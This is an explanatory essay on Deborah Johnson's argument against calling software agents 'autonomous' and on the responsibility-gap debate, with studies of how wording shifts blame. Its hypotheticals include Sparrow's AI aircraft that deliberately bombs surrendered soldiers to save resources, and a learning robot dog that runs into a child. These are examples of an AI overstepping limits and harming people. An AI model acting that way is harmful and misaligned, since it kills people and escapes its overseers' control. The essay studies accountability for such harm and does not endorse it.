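# Deborah Johnson on software agents, anticipatory ethics and accountability

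## What problem did Johnson's chapter address?

Deborah G. Johnson is an American philosopher and one of the founders of computer ethics. In 2011 she published a book chapter, *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability*, about programs that carry out tasks for people without step-by-step human control. Engineers and philosophers often called such programs "autonomous agents". Johnson worried that describing a program as autonomous could make it easier to say that no human is accountable for the harm it does. She wanted to change the description while the technology was still at an early stage, and she offered her argument as an example of what she called anticipatory ethics.

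Johnson received her doctorate from the University of Kansas in 1976. Her *Computer Ethics* (1985) was the first significant textbook in the field, and many universities soon adopted it for their courses. In 2001 she moved to the University of Virginia, where she held a chair in applied ethics in the engineering school until she retired in 2016.

Johnson's chapter appeared in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Springer, 2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. By "the pacing problem", the editors meant that science and technology were speeding up while the law and ethics that should oversee them were slowing down. For example, in 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, on the assumption that carcinogens were rare. Scientists soon had evidence that perhaps half of all chemicals cause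 some cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

Lawyers who worry that law lags behind technology have mostly looked for ways to make rules easier to revise, such as statutes that expire unless the legislature renews them. Johnson instead asked whether ethical concerns could be raised while engineers were still working out what they were building. She had a good example of legal lag in software. American liability law for faulty software was a patchwork, partly because courts treat products and services differently and software fits neither category well.

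### What people meant by a software agent

By 2011 computer scientists had used the term "agent" for well over a decade without agreeing on what it covered. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten existing definitions and found no consensus. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. By "autonomous" they meant only that the system "exercises control over its own actions". A payroll program fails this test because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change its later input. A spell checker that corrects text as someone types might pass, and a thermostat does pass, as they conceded.

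One of Johnson's simpler examples is a program that buys a product for its user. Other programs bargain with one another over resources, and the designer's main problem is choosing a program's bargaining strategy. Her most elaborate example is the software on an Earth observation satellite that selects which events on the ground to monitor. All of these programs run at a distance from the people who deploy them, but Johnson thought they were distinguished instead by the kind of decision they make and by their capacity to learn and to act without a prompt, often through processes that neither designers nor users can see into. Some make what she called second-order decisions, which change how the program itself operates.

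The satellite deserves a closer look, because its engineers documented it well. NASA's Earth Observing-1 began flying the software in 2003. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, describe a typical run:

- People on the ground send up a list of targets, such as Mount Etna in Sicily.
- A planning program on board schedules images of each target.
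- Once the satellite has taken an image, other software searches it for signs of fresh lava or an active vent.
- If that software detects new activity, it generates a new goal and the planner schedules another image. If it detects none, the satellite does not transmit the picture.

A spacecraft in this kind of orbit has about eight ten-minute contacts with the ground each day, so it must run unsupervised for long stretches. By April 2005 the software had acquired more than 1,500 images and had once run continuously for three weeks.

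NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which developed the software, described it to the public in bolder terms. *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* (2004) reported that the software had observed Mount Erebus in Antarctica "on its own without human interaction". This is true in that nobody on the ground ordered the follow-up pictures. But people supplied the satellite's initial targets, and scientists labelled the data used for its snow and ice detectors. A ground team maintained the orbit, and engineers kept the software off the main spacecraft processor as a safety measure.

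The satellite was not especially opaque either. Chien and colleagues preferred to store its knowledge in explicit models, partly because people could read and check these more easily than code. Johnson's worst case requires software that acts without a human command at each step and that people can no longer understand. The satellite is good evidence that software in 2011 could act this way, but much weaker evidence that people could no longer understand it.

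### Why she called "autonomous agent" a metaphor

In everyday speech, an agent is often a person who acts for someone else with permission, as an estate agent does. Calling a program an agent likens it to such a person. Calling it "autonomous" stretches the comparison further, because the word means roughly that the software can operate without direct human intervention, whereas in moral philosophy an autonomous person is self-governing and therefore answerable for what they do.

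Johnson noticed that nobody seemed to claim a single, objective meaning for the term. Programmers used it to describe what their systems did without technical detail, while philosophers and cognitive scientists tied it to particular theories. One pair of researchers she quotes put people and robots in the same category, as "natural" and "artificial" agents.

Johnson granted that the metaphor of software as an agent is useful, since it lets people describe a program as negotiating, for instance. But she worried that metaphors can also bring in false assumptions and hide important features of the thing they explain. This one links software to a long line of fictional creations that escape their makers, from Frankenstein's monster to HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. It also recalls a widely read 2000 essay in which the technologist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics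 together might produce entities that would make humans irrelevant.

Johnson's full case against the word "autonomous" also relies on her stated premise that such talk affects what engineers eventually build, as well as how the public understands it. The premise is plausible, but she gives no example of a design team that built something different because of the word.

### The worst case

To show what was at stake, Johnson set out a scenario in five steps:

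1. People put very powerful software agents to work in activities that matter greatly to human well-being.
2. The agents act autonomously, and no human can understand what they have learned or how they make many of their decisions.
3. The behaviour of one agent is the major factor in a catastrophe, such as an industrial accident, the launch of a nuclear weapon or a large power failure.
4. The victims and the public demand an explanation, and they want someone to answer for the harm.
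5. They hear in reply that the agent's behaviour led to the event, that no human can understand why it did what it did, and that therefore no human is responsible.

Johnson does not specify who gives the answer in the fifth step. It would most likely come from the people who built or deployed the agent, who also have the most to gain if the public accepts it.

The argument infers that nobody is responsible for a machine's behaviour from the fact that nobody understands why it behaved as it did. That "therefore" holds only if people must understand a machine's behaviour before they can be answerable for it, and someone who knowingly deployed a machine that nobody understood might seem answerable for that decision. Johnson also separates causation from accountability. She accepts that software behaviour contributes causally to harmful events, but treats who must answer for them as a different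 question. So the third step could be true and the conclusion of the fifth still false.

Johnson noted that designers were already building programs that learn and change their strategies as they run. She did not predict that the scenario would happen, but she expected that when such a program harmed somebody, people would ask who was accountable. By this she meant who had a norm to meet, who must explain the failure to meet it, and who may face consequences. She thought the prevailing way of describing software agents would give people a ready excuse. She called the result a "collision" between the technology and existing moral and legal practices of accountability.

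### Two pictures of how technology develops

Whether anyone can prevent such a collision depends on how technologies come to take the form they do. Johnson writes that for much of the twentieth century, ethicists paid little attention to technology. They took ethics to be about human conduct and regarded tools as neutral. When they did turn to technology, most used what she calls the social impact framework.

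In this picture, scientists and engineers work more or less apart from society. Nature determines science and engineers apply it, so the design of an aeroplane or a power plant can seem to be determined by nature too. Values come in only after the engineers deliver the finished product, when society decides whether to adopt it.

This leaves ethicists to react. They can show that a surveillance system violates privacy, call for ramps beside staircases so that people in wheelchairs can get in, or ask whether a hospital's procedure for sharing out scarce treatment is fair. Johnson does not dismiss such work, and she credits the framework with letting biomedical, computer and environmental ethics flourish. But ethicists who wait until technologies are delivered tend to notice those that disrupt moral practices and overlook those that fit in, so they acquire a reputation for being against technology.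 Johnson sees a more serious problem in how the framework draws attention away from the period when engineers and their funders settle what a technology will be. In a footnote, she says she presumed this framework in most of her early work, including the 1985 textbook.

The alternative came from science and technology studies, which examines how social life and technical work shape each other. Scholars in this field hold that technologies develop through social processes. Funders choose which projects to support, interested parties press for some features over others, and politics and history influence the outcome. Nature limits what will work but does not determine the design. Moral beliefs also shape science and technology. Johnson's examples are the dispute over stem cell research and the rules on human and animal subjects, both of which have affected the research that scientists do.

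These scholars also define a technology more broadly, as a sociotechnical system in which artifacts, people, practices and institutions together perform a task. Johnson points out that software does nothing by itself. It needs hardware, electricity, and people who type, respond to what appears on a screen and interpret the output. On this view, the volcano-watching satellite includes the ground team that sends the targets and the scientists who use the pictures, as well as the program on board.

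Moral ideas have always influenced technology, usually without anyone planning it, but people could arrange for this to happen deliberately and early. Johnson considered the first point the easy part and wrote that the hard part was working out how to bring ethicists and ethical ideas into development explicitly and effectively.

### Anticipatory ethics and the nanotechnology precedent

Johnson defines anticipatory ethics as engaging with the ethical implications of a technology while it is in the earliest stages of development, in order to influence how it develops. This excludes assessing a finished product, or forecasting harms early without aiming to change what engineers build.

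She had already discussed the idea in a 2010 article on the role of ethics in science and engineering. Later writers have kept the term and credited her with it. The philosopher Seth Lazar cites the 2011 chapter in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, where he defends a version of the approach against critics who think it feeds hype or relies on bad predictions. His example is a newer kind of software agent that uses a large language model to reason through complex tasks and performs them without direct human supervision.

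Johnson thought software agents were an ideal case because the technology was in its early stages. By 2011, though, researchers had been arguing over definitions since at least the mid-1990s, and the satellite software had been in orbit for eight years. It was still unsettled how people would understand these programs and who would answer for them, and she hoped to influence both.

She used nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, as a precedent. In 2003 the U.S. Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which set up a national research programme and required it to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". Johnson quotes this clause but shortens it with an ellipsis. The omitted words are relevant to her own subject because they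 list, among the concerns, the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

The U.S. Congress also specified how the programme should address these concerns. The programme had to fund research into them and publicise the results, and the new interdisciplinary research centres had to include work on them. The programme also had to integrate this research with the technical work "insofar as possible" and hold regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels. Every three years, outside reviewers from the National Research Council would judge, among other things, whether the programme had given the concerns adequate consideration.

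In Johnson's view, legislators had deliberately structured this research environment so that ethics came in early. She also acknowledged that money helped, since the mandate came with resources and scholars responded by producing a literature on "nanoethics". The law fits the first condition of her definition better than the second. Congress required people to consider ethical concerns during development, but the clause does not oblige engineers to change a design because of them.

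The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* authorised agency spending only through fiscal year 2008, three years before Johnson's chapter appeared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. But the act's ethics clause was still in place after Congress amended the statute in December 2022.

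## Why did Johnson oppose calling software agents autonomous?

Johnson tried to change how people conceived of software agents rather than asking for a law to match the nanotechnology act. In her chapter for Marchant and colleagues, she admitted that this was an odd kind of argument, since people may use words as they wish and would not say "autonomous" if they did not find it useful.

She did not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

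1. The way people conceive of a technology during its development affects what engineers build and how everyone else understands it.
2. A software agent works only in combination with hardware and people, so anyone who speaks of "the agent" has chosen where to draw a line around it.
3. To call the agent autonomous is to draw the line around the program alone, which separates its behaviour from the people who design and use it.
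4. Once people make that separation, they will be tempted to hold the software accountable for harm instead of a human.
5. Humans should remain accountable for the harm that software agents do.
6. Therefore, people should conceive of software agents as human-made components of sociotechnical systems, which humans set up for human purposes.

Johnson called this an argument for a "moral ontology". Ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist. Johnson wanted people to consider who should answer for a software agent when deciding what kind of thing it is, rather than only afterwards.

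### Where the argument came from

Five years earlier, Johnson had argued on different grounds that computers are not moral agents. In *Computer systems* (2006), she started from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent has mental states, including an intention to act. These states cause the agent's body to move, and the movement affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson accepted that computers can meet every part of this account except the first, since a program's internal states cause its outputs, and the outputs can hurt people. But she held that computers have no mental states, and that even if some of their internal states counted as mental, none would be an intention to act that arose from freedom.

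Some programs are nondeterministic, and one could argue that this gives them a kind of freedom. Johnson replied that nobody can know whether their indeterminism is like human indeterminism in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to leave the question open, but she concluded that computers can never be moral agents.

She did not think this made computers morally neutral. Her example was a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. No soldier acts when the mine explodes, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under a footstep. Johnson then considered a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods. Its designer and user may eventually not know exactly how it works. For Johnson this only means that they are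 taking a risk, because the program learns the way somebody programmed it to.

At the end of the article, Johnson wrote that calling computers moral agents would encourage technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people choose. People who believe this have little reason to intervene in how engineers design computers.

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) argued that people should keep software conceptually "tethered" to the humans who design and use it. The 2011 chapter extends this argument. The 2008 version improves on the 2006 one because it does not require anyone to settle whether a machine could have a mind, since the danger lies in how people will use the description of software as autonomous.

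### Answering for the past and showing good conduct in advance

Johnson's case for tethering draws on how accountability works in practice. Accountability is retrospective when people answer for something that has already happened. After Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast in 2005, the public held the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to account for its slow response. The agency's director lost his job, and people trusted the agency less. The financier Bernard Madoff was also held to account when he went to prison for running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

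Accountability is prospective when people are reminded of their duties or have to show in advance that they are meeting them. For example, employees fill in conflict-of-interest forms to show they have no relationships that might bias their decisions, and public companies publish reports to show they are fulfilling their responsibilities to stockholders.

Each practice supports the other. Organisations ask for forms and reports to prevent events that would later call for an explanation. When a court sends someone like Madoff to prison, other people see that they too may have to answer for what they do.

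If people attend only to the program, nobody in particular has to show that it is fit for use before an accident or explain what went wrong afterwards. Johnson thought this risk was greater because American liability law for software was unsettled.

Hurricane Katrina can also illustrate Johnson's distinction between causing harm and being accountable for it, although she did not use the example that way. FEMA had a duty to respond quickly and had to answer for failing to do so, even though it did not cause the hurricane.

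### The case for artificial moral agents

Many philosophers and computer scientists thought it was reasonable to treat some software as a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, gave the most influential argument. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to consider. At a given level, an agent has to be:

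- interactive, so that it responds to its surroundings;
- autonomous, so that it can change its state without an outside stimulus;
- adaptive, so that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of their examples is a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, removes beads after a loss and adds them after a draw or a win. Someone who watches many games sees the play improve, so at that level the device is adaptive and counts as an agent. It doesn't count as one at the level of someone who can also see the beads and the instructions, because that person sees a fixed procedure.

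Floridi and Sanders called an agent a moral agent if it can do good or evil. They imagined a human and an artificial agent in a hospital, one of which kills a patient while the other cures her. An observer who knows only that both respond, change and learn cannot tell which is human, so Floridi and Sanders counted both as moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders did not think that software could deserve praise or blame. They said that it could be "accountable" without being responsible, meaning that it can be the source of a good or evil act. They compared it to a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives without being morally responsible for doing so. In their view, if a program does harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without first working out which of the many programmers, managers and testers was at fault. People are also less likely to insist on finding a human to blame.

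Deleting a program is not accountability in Johnson's sense, because the program has not explained why it failed to meet a norm. Johnson could agree that people should repair or delete a harmful program straight away. The disagreement is over whether people who call the program a moral agent will still ask who released it.

Researchers in machine ethics had the more practical aim of making machines follow acceptable moral principles when making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the philosopher James Moor's distinction between three kinds of ethical machine. The designers of an implicit ethical agent, such as a secure cash machine, have built in the relevant values. An explicit ethical agent can use a model of ethics to work out what to do. A full ethical agent could also justify its judgements, much as a person can.

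Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that machines would need moral reasoning abilities because people were starting to use them without direct control. A driverless car might have to decide whether to brake for a dog when braking could injure the driver behind. People can want the car to decide well without believing that it deserves blame. Wallach and Allen also acknowledged a danger similar to the one that concerned Johnson. If engineers concentrate on a robot's moral reasoning and neglect the system around it, people may become more confused about who is responsible.

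### Refrigerators, autopilots and tables

Johnson replied to the simplest opposing view, that "autonomous" just means that something operates on its own. Her refrigerator seems to do this because its thermostat keeps the temperature steady, but it works only because many people maintain the power grid it draws on. She also has to buy food, open and close the door, and pay the electricity bill. People have decided that "the refrigerator" means only the box in the kitchen, not the grid or the people it depends on.

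Johnson treated the automatic pilot the same way. It may switch on when a human pilot presses a button or by itself under certain conditions, but humans chose that feature of the design in both cases. The autopilot is part of an aeroplane, which is part of an air transport system, and people choose which of these to treat as the whole. Johnson did not object to people drawing such boundaries, but she wanted them to consider accountability when they did.

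Her last example is about words that change meaning as they pass from one group to another. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, applied Floridi and Sanders's own method to the tables that control an artificial agent's behaviour. Johnson summarises the result: a program can be autonomous to users, who cannot change its table, but not to designers, who can. A user who hears that the program is "autonomous" might wrongly conclude that nobody controls it.

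Grodzinsky and colleagues also considered agents that can modify their own tables. They argued that if the table is fixed, the designer bears full responsibility for what the agent does. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and learn from experience, they thought the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility. This is a more direct answer than the refrigerator example, because Grodzinsky and colleagues accept Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction and still hold a human responsible.

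### Humans depend on larger systems too

The refrigerator example has an obvious weakness, because if depending on other people and things ruled out autonomy, no human would be autonomous. A human pilot, for example, depends on an aeroplane, air traffic control and the people who grow the pilot's food, yet nobody concludes that pilots lack autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people attribute autonomy to one another in degrees, and that parents, peers and addictions can all reduce it.

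Dependence does not rule out autonomy in the engineers' sense either, since a plugged-in refrigerator can run for weeks without anyone intervening.

Johnson needs another difference to separate the autopilot from the pilot. The one in her 2006 article is that people deliberately made the autopilot and installed it for their own purposes. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have since defended a similar view, arguing that a robot cannot have the autonomy needed for moral agency because its capacities result from engineering and programming.

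But even if a program had full moral autonomy, its makers and users might still have to answer for what it did. Employers often have to answer for harm their employees do at work, even though employees are autonomous people. "Autonomous" therefore does not imply that no one else is accountable. Johnson's fourth premise is best understood as a prediction about how people will reason once they accept the word.

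### Choosing a concept for its effects

A critic could also object that the bad effects of calling software agents autonomous are no evidence that the description is false.

Johnson argues that the facts do not settle whether software agents are autonomous, because "autonomous" has no single agreed meaning and people draw the boundaries of objects for many purposes. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes a related position. She defines a moral agent as something a society deems responsible for its actions, and argues that people can choose whether to build machines that fit that role. Floridi and Sanders also appealed to effects, claiming that their wider concept of a moral agent would, among its benefits, free the development of artificial agents from a limiting view.

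This defence works only where the facts leave the choice of words open. An accident investigator needs to know whether a human approved the program's last action and whether the program had changed its own rules. A vocabulary that made these facts hard to state would be a bad one, even if it helped accountability. Johnson thought hers would avoid this problem, since people could still explain how the software and hardware behaved.

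Johnson is less consistent about how much choice people have in deciding where an object ends. In discussing the refrigerator, she writes that people make this decision, perhaps arbitrarily. A page later, she states as a fact that software agents "are sociotechnical systems", and she uses this to reject the claim that they simply are autonomous. If the boundary is a choice, her opponents can draw it elsewhere, and she has to show that her boundary has better effects.

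### Does the wording change whom people blame?

Johnson gave no evidence that describing software as an autonomous agent shifts blame away from humans. Researchers have since tested similar descriptions.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. Christie's announced that it was "not the product of a human mind". The Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image received all the money, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code the collective had apparently reused.

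In one of their experiments, participants (about 320, judging by the reported statistics) read about the making of an AI artwork. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, while others read about an AI artist with human-like qualities. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, as Johnson would expect, but they also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the second group again assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist. Describing the AI as human-like therefore shifted responsibility from the user to a maker, and did not excuse humans in general.

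Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, studied a case closer to Johnson's concern. They analysed answers from 122 students who had read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the program "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed the program, which "generated" the recommendation. Students then rated each party's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100:

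| Party | Average rating, AI described as agent | Average rating, AI described as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

These averages barely differ. The ratings were unevenly spread, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. They found that students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text described it as an agent. They also reported that this description made students hold the company less responsible, but the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version. The study is therefore modest evidence that wording can make inexperienced readers blame the software more, and poor evidence that it makes readers blame the company less.

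In a larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 815 participants passages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like descriptions. The wording did not substantially change participants' perceptions of AI. A separate text about the dangers of AI did, so a short passage could change people's minds. But the study measured views of AI in general, and a single reading is a poor test of a word like "autonomous", which engineers and the public hear for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that also raises Johnson's concern about misplaced responsibility, calls for controlled and long-term studies.

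These three experiments test the part of Johnson's argument about public understanding, but they used human-like descriptions in general and did not isolate the word "autonomous". They do not test her first premise, because they did not examine what engineers build.

Other studies bear less directly on Johnson's argument because they vary what the machine does instead of how people describe it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), giving an AI more agency changed how much participants blamed the AI and its human user, but not how much they blamed the developer. When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants held the user less responsible and judged the AI much as before. People can evidently see an AI as a major cause of harm and still hold its developer responsible.

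The risk may also arise before anyone assigns blame. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to perform tasks that rewarded cheating. People induced more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do. Requiring users to give explicit instructions might therefore do more for accountability than renaming the technology. Johnson conceded that dropping the word "autonomous" might be neither the only nor the best way to deal with accountability.

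## Can a technology leave no human responsible?

In 2011 Johnson feared a "deflection of responsibility" from people to programs. Two philosophers had already gone further, arguing that some machines would leave nobody who ought to answer for the harm they do. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Johnson's 2011 chapter does not use the term "responsibility gap" or cite either philosopher, but she replied to both in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), which appeared in print in 2015.

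### Losing control of a machine that learns

Matthias started from the idea that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and anyone who then uses it as instructed takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

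A machine that goes on learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, because no manual can specify what it will do. Matthias gave several examples:

- A vehicle on Mars records which kinds of ground were easy to cross, uses these records to choose a route and falls into a hole.
- A lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost.
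- A robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

In each case the operator did not choose the movement and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The mistake is also not an ordinary defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. He argued that society must either stop using them, which he thought unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

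Two of Matthias's footnotes point towards a different conclusion. In one, he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In the other, about a program that diagnoses cancer, he wrote that society as a whole decides to use a technology it knows to be risky. Matthias treated the sale of the lifts separately from the lift's behaviour on the day in question. Much of Johnson's reply makes decisions to sell or use a technology the main issue.

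Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow then asked who should stand trial.

Sparrow did not think the programmers could be responsible, provided they had not been negligent. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less they determine its choices, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will go astray. But Sparrow thought this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He also ruled out the machine, because only something that can suffer can be punished. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders cannot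 fully control and nobody can fairly blame.

Sparrow held that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not deploy these weapons. He wrote that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This is nearly the inference Johnson expected people to draw from the word "autonomous". But Sparrow drew it to keep the weapons out of use, so the word is also useful to people who are not trying to escape blame.

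### Two decisions instead of one

Johnson first objected that these arguments rest on a form of technological determinism, since Matthias and Sparrow seemed to assume that machines would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. She cited a 2012 US Department of Defense report as evidence that engineers could take another direction. The report suggested that military robots would develop less towards independence and more towards supporting human decisions.

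This criticism fits Matthias better than Sparrow. Sparrow thought armies would probably use more and more of these weapons, but he argued that they should choose not to.

Johnson's stronger point holds however engineering develops. A responsibility gap would occur only if people decided both to release a machine that nobody can understand or control and to accept that nobody answers for what it does. They could release such a machine and still hold someone responsible for it.

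To explain why, Johnson used Bovens's definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of government in the European Union. Her 2011 chapter had already tied accountability to explanations and consequences. For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist, which can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which can be informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens thought that without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. So a company that chooses to publish a report on an accident is not accountable for the accident unless someone can question the company and act on the answer.

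People create relationships of accountability, so a machine's inner workings cannot determine who is in one. Johnson pointed out that the public expects engineers to account for their work partly because engineers have encouraged this, for example by publishing codes of conduct. In the future, people might demand an explanation from the manufacturer, from several parties or even from the robot, or they might not demand one from anybody. Johnson therefore accepted that a responsibility gap may occur, but only as "the result of human choices". She preferred to keep humans responsible because this puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable.

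She also addressed what philosophers call the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a modern technology that it is hard to say who should be held accountable when it fails. An accident may result from a poor design, a faulty part, unclear instructions or careless use. Johnson argued that each group is accountable for its own contribution, so investigators have more people to question.

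### What changes when a car drives itself

Johnson turned this reply into practical advice with Merel Noorman, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Johnson and Noorman, in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), proposed four principles:

1. People should understand artificial agents as sociotechnical systems.
2. They should address responsibility while the technology is still in the early stages of development.
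3. They should always put claims about what an artificial agent can do in a particular context.
4. They should think about responsibility in terms of practices, such as training, orders and penalties, that tell people what others expect of them.

The third principle is more useful than just avoiding the word "autonomous". *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), a longer version of the same advice, gives the example of a military drone that can take off, land and fly between set points on its own. People who hear the drone called autonomous in this sense can't tell whether it can choose a target. An operator may also have to watch it closely when conditions are irregular. If the manufacturer explains all this, operators know what they still have to do.

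Johnson and Noorman used a self-driving car to show that people can be responsible for tasks that a machine performs. The car takes over steering and working the pedals from the driver, while people still switch it on and off, maintain its software and decide when and where to go. The manufacturer, the owner and the officials who license the car all have responsibilities, including for the tasks the car has taken over.

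In 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" of the car. Given this distinction, the label identifies what performs the driving tasks but does not show that the software, rather than Google, has to explain a crash.

Johnson and Noorman also recommended that designers build in a device that records what the machine and the people do. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist. Without a record, the manufacturer could claim that the owner had ignored a warning, and the owner could deny there was one. A recorder could settle the dispute, but only if the designers had installed it before the accident, which illustrates the second principle.

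However, a recorder's data cannot establish what anyone's duties were. The data might show that the owner had not updated the software, but that is a failure of duty only if someone had already made updates the owner's job. The data might also show that everyone did their job and that the car had learned something nobody expected. Matthias was concerned with this case, and better evidence does not resolve it.

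### Whether the blame is fair

Matthias asked whether it would be fair to hold anyone responsible. Johnson addressed a different question by showing that people could set up a practice of holding someone accountable. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), explain much of the debate through this difference between being responsible and being held responsible. Some philosophers think a person must have certain capacities, such as control, before others may hold them responsible. Others think the practice of holding people responsible comes first and determines who is responsible.

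An obvious difficulty for the second view, which is closer to Johnson's, is that young children would not become morally responsible just because most people began to hold them responsible. Similarly, a rule that made the passenger answer for everything a self-driving car did would create accountability in Bovens's sense, but the passenger could reasonably call it unfair. Sparrow had already agreed that an army could simply make the commanding officer responsible, but he thought this risked punishing officers for things they could not control.

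Johnson's reply relied partly on Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), who held in *Learning robots interacting with humans* that people can be responsible for things they do not control. Her example was strict liability, a legal rule under which someone may have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Marino and Tamburrini had given other examples in an earlier article, *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006). They noted that parents sometimes have to answer for damage their children do, and that producers have to answer for harm to consumers because they expect to profit from their products.

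These examples refute Matthias's claim that manufacturers and operators could not justly be held liable. He also claimed that they were not morally responsible, and Marino and Tamburrini accepted that the missing control could leave nobody *morally* responsible. A company can owe compensation for an accident that it did everything reasonable to prevent, so its liability does not show that anyone deserves blame.

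Johnson's side has a better answer in the work of the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Oimann and Tollon discuss. He argues that a commander who cannot control the particular harm an autonomous weapon does may still control the *risk* of harm. The same is true of the robot dog's maker, who could not have predicted that the robot would gallop into this child, but knew that it would change how it walked and sold it for home use anyway. It is fair to ask the maker why nothing limited the robot's speed.

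Matthias rejected this kind of reasoning in the case of the lifts, writing that knowing how well most of them perform is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But people often have to answer for the risks they take without any such guarantee. A builder who leaves bricks on a high ledge is to blame if one falls, even though nobody could have predicted which brick would fall or whom it would hit.

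### Owing an answer without being at fault

In the remaining cases, everyone took reasonable care and the machine still hurt somebody. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) approaches them through an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be appalling for him to say that the death had nothing to do with him.

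Kiener argues that the driver owes the child's parents an answer because he caused the death and because anyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. He might answer briefly, saying that he did his best, explaining what happened and acknowledging his part in it. Under strict liability he might have to pay however careful he had been, but on Kiener's account he can avoid blame and penalties by showing that he took care.

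Kiener then applies this to a driverless vehicle. Carol designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The vehicle speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener thinks that both Carol and Dan are answerable for it. The testers, regulators and designers who contributed may be answerable too. He concludes that artificial intelligence creates an "abundance" of responsibility instead of a gap.

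Kiener's argument is the best support for Johnson's position, because accountability as she understood it includes giving an explanation. It is fair to ask a careful engineer to explain what happened, even if punishing that engineer would be unjust. Kiener admits that his argument is not decisive, and a critic could object that an explanation is much less than Matthias had in mind. But Matthias began his article by defining a responsible person as either someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or someone whom others may rightly resent, praise or blame. Kiener's argument closes much of the gap in the first sense. In the second sense, there may still be accidents for which nobody deserves blame.

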